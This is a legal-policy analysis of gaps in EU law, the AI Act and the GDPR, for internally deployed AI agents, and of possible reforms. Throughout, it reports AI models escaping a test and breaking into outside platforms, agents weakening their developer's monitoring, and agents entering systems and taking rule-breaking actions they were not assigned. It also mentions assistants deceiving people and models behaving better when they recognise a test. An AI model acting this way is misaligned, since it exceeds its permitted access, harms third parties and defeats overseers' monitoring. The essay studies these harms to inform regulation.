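Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines "internal deployment" as making a model available only within the company that developed it. Internal deployment became an urgent concern in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role". Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents, each affecting three outside organisations.

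Companies have a strong textual argument that the AI Act does not cover such tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the Act's scope as depending on providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models. The researcher Gianmarco Gori calls the Act "product legislation" for this reason in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

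The law firm Weil advises that a model used only internally generally falls outside the Act if the company could supply its products and services without it and its use leaves people's rights untouched. Both conditions come from recital 97, which also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's relevant obligations. A frontier developer therefore has a weaker basis for relying on the recital than a firm with a small internal model.

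The Commission told Soares that providers must assess systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. That would include the months before release, when laboratories test a model and often use it themselves. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2(1) that would bring internal deployment under the Act, and examines the objections based on the research exemptions.

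Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. A regulator could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the model is attacking a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial, outside a laboratory, to see whether a system works for its intended purpose. A developer whose model escaped could reply that it was trying to keep the test contained.

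The companies' argument seems stronger for genuine tests than for ordinary use. A laboratory that evaluates a model in a closed environment is clearly testing it, but "testing" is a poor description of staff using the same model every day to write code for the business. On this view, the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring during routine coding tasks would be harder to exempt than the models that escaped a test, even though the escapes did more damage.

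The first investigations may settle part of the dispute. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), writes that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

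It is also unclear which incidents a laboratory must report. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to do so, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. OpenAI did not report an earlier escape, in May, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the Act required a report.

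The GDPR has no general exemption for testing unreleased products. If a laboratory's model copied the personal data of a platform's users, the laboratory could not defend itself by saying the model was never on sale. But a laboratory outside the EU could argue that an internal test falls outside the regulation's territorial scope because it is not part of any service the laboratory offers to Europeans. SB 53 avoids this question by expressly requiring large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

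### Five recurring gaps

When data protection law does not apply, the most common reason is that no personal data is involved, as with the statistics portal, the disabled monitoring and the fake hotel reviews. The AI Act does not completely fill this gap. For example, an assistant that opens accounts under invented names to buy extra concert tickets is not a high-risk system, and its conduct is not a systemic risk, so neither A nor B has a clear duty under the Act to prevent that conduct.

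Many victims are also not users, and some have no connection with the deployer. Data protection law can protect a friend whose emails an assistant reads, but not a neighbour who breathes a toxic gas. EU product liability law may help her more. Under the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and people injured by defective software can claim compensation even if they never bought it. But Gori notes that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of the product against its will. It is not clear how courts would apply that defence to an escaped model.

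An agent can also cause harm before anyone has decided to process data. A DPIA describes the processing that a controller plans, and nobody at OpenAI planned for an agent to enter the Medicare portal. If such an agent reaches personal data, the company can hardly avoid responsibility by blaming its own software. But assessing planned processing could not have alerted the company to a target that the agent chose for itself.

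Open weights create a gap in both kinds of law. If B publishes its model's weights, an attacker can run the model on his own computer, where B cannot see his prompts or cut off his access. Article 55 still requires B to test an open model with systemic risk before release, but an order to recall the model would not remove copies already downloaded. Someone can also retrain a copy so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Under the Commission's guidelines, that person normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

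Finally, nobody has a general duty to test how an assistant behaves. The GDPR requires A to test its security, and Article 55 of the AI Act requires B to test for systemic risks. From December 2027, providers of high-risk systems will have to test them against suitable performance measures. None of these rules requires A to find out whether its assistant lies to shopkeepers, ignores a website's rules or hides its mistakes from the customer.

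AI law also has enforcement problems. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing a market restriction can say it has fixed the fault or switched to another model. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until the company has solved the problem. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

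### A statutory duty of loyalty for AI assistants

One proposal is to write the duty that Richards and Hartzog advocate into a law on AI assistants. A company offering an assistant would have to put the user's interests ahead of its own whenever the assistant chose, recommended or bought something for them. If the company took a hidden commission on a florist the assistant chose, the duty would apply whether or not the choice used personal data. The company would also find it harder to defend a companion chatbot that keeps a depressed man talking because long conversations are profitable.

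A regulator could test an assistant for disloyalty by giving it 100 choices between two equally good shops, only one of which pays a commission, and varying which shop appears first. A neutral assistant should pick the commission-paying shop about 50 times. If it picks that shop 80 times, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the company has to explain the result. Such a test partly answers Khan and Pozen's complaint that the duties are vague, at least for purchases. Advice about a marriage or an illness would be much harder to test, because people disagree about which answer serves the user best.

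The proposal does little to protect people other than the user. A perfectly loyal assistant might buy the extra concert tickets because its user wants them, or help the criminal attack the hospital. Human fiduciaries face the same conflict, and the law deals with it by forbidding a lawyer to commit crimes for a client. A statute for assistants would need a similar limit. In the hacking cases, most of the protection would come from that limit, which is unrelated to loyalty.

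The law would also have to bind the right company. Suppose company A sells an assistant built on company B's model. If B trained the model to favour B's own products, A might sell a disloyal assistant without knowing it. A duty that covered only A would give B no reason to stop. Lawmakers could extend the duty to B for choices it trained into the model, though it will often be hard to prove where a preference came from.

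### Data regulators as enforcers of AI law

Countries could instead give data protection authorities more responsibility for AI law. The AI Act already points to them as supervisors of some high-risk systems used in policing, migration and the courts. In July 2024 the EDPB recommended that member states give these authorities a wider role, especially for high-risk systems likely to affect people's rights.

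This makes sense for a bank's scoring tool. The same authority could read the bank's DPIA, check its human oversight and investigate a complaint about an automated refusal. Data protection authorities are independent of government by law and have years of experience inspecting companies. The Irish DPC has already examined more AI products than most new AI regulators will examine for some time.

Giving this work to data protection authorities makes less sense for frontier models. The AI Office alone enforces Article 55, and splitting that work among national authorities would recreate the disputes over jurisdiction that ended Italy's case against OpenAI. Few data protection authorities have the skills to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack. noyb's complaint about the false murder story was still pending after twenty months, so the same system seems unlikely to cope with an escaped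 agent. In India, the plan would give more work to a Data Protection Board that has no members.

Appointing a new enforcer would also leave the existing gaps in the law. If the law does not require A to test its assistant for cheating, a new authority could not enforce that duty either.

### Joint assessments

A single assessment could combine a company's DPIA, its model test results and, if it needs one, its FRIA. The AI Act already lets a FRIA build on a DPIA, and it requires deployers of high-risk systems to use the provider's information when preparing a DPIA. A joint assessment would extend this approach to products such as A's assistant, for which the law now requires only a DPIA.

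The tests would be the useful part. B could supply its test results for the model, and A could test the finished assistant, because the tools and permissions that A adds affect what the model can do. Suppose A gives the assistant 200 tasks that are easier to complete by breaking a rule, and it breaks a rule in 6 of them, or 3%. If 200,000 customers each make one such request a month, A should expect about 6,000 violations a month. That scale would not be clear from a DPIA that rated misconduct as "unlikely".

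Combining the documents would achieve little by itself. The deployer would still rate its own risks and could choose easy tests. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better than they would in ordinary use. Putting everything in one document might also lead the deployer to neglect one concern in favour of another, as the dispute over Microsoft 365 Copilot's harmful-content filters suggests. For the assessment to make much difference, the law would have to make the tests compulsory, require new ones when the model changes, and give a regulator the results.

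That reform would be cheaper than creating a new regulator and less contentious than defining loyalty, and it would directly address the lack of a duty to test behaviour. It would not cover a person who downloads an open model for private use, and the testing it requires might not have predicted the Medicare breach. Australia's plan to require rapid notification and make it an offence not to take reasonable precautions is more promising for agents that do something their developers did not foresee. The developer would have to report the intrusion even if the agent had read only statistics.
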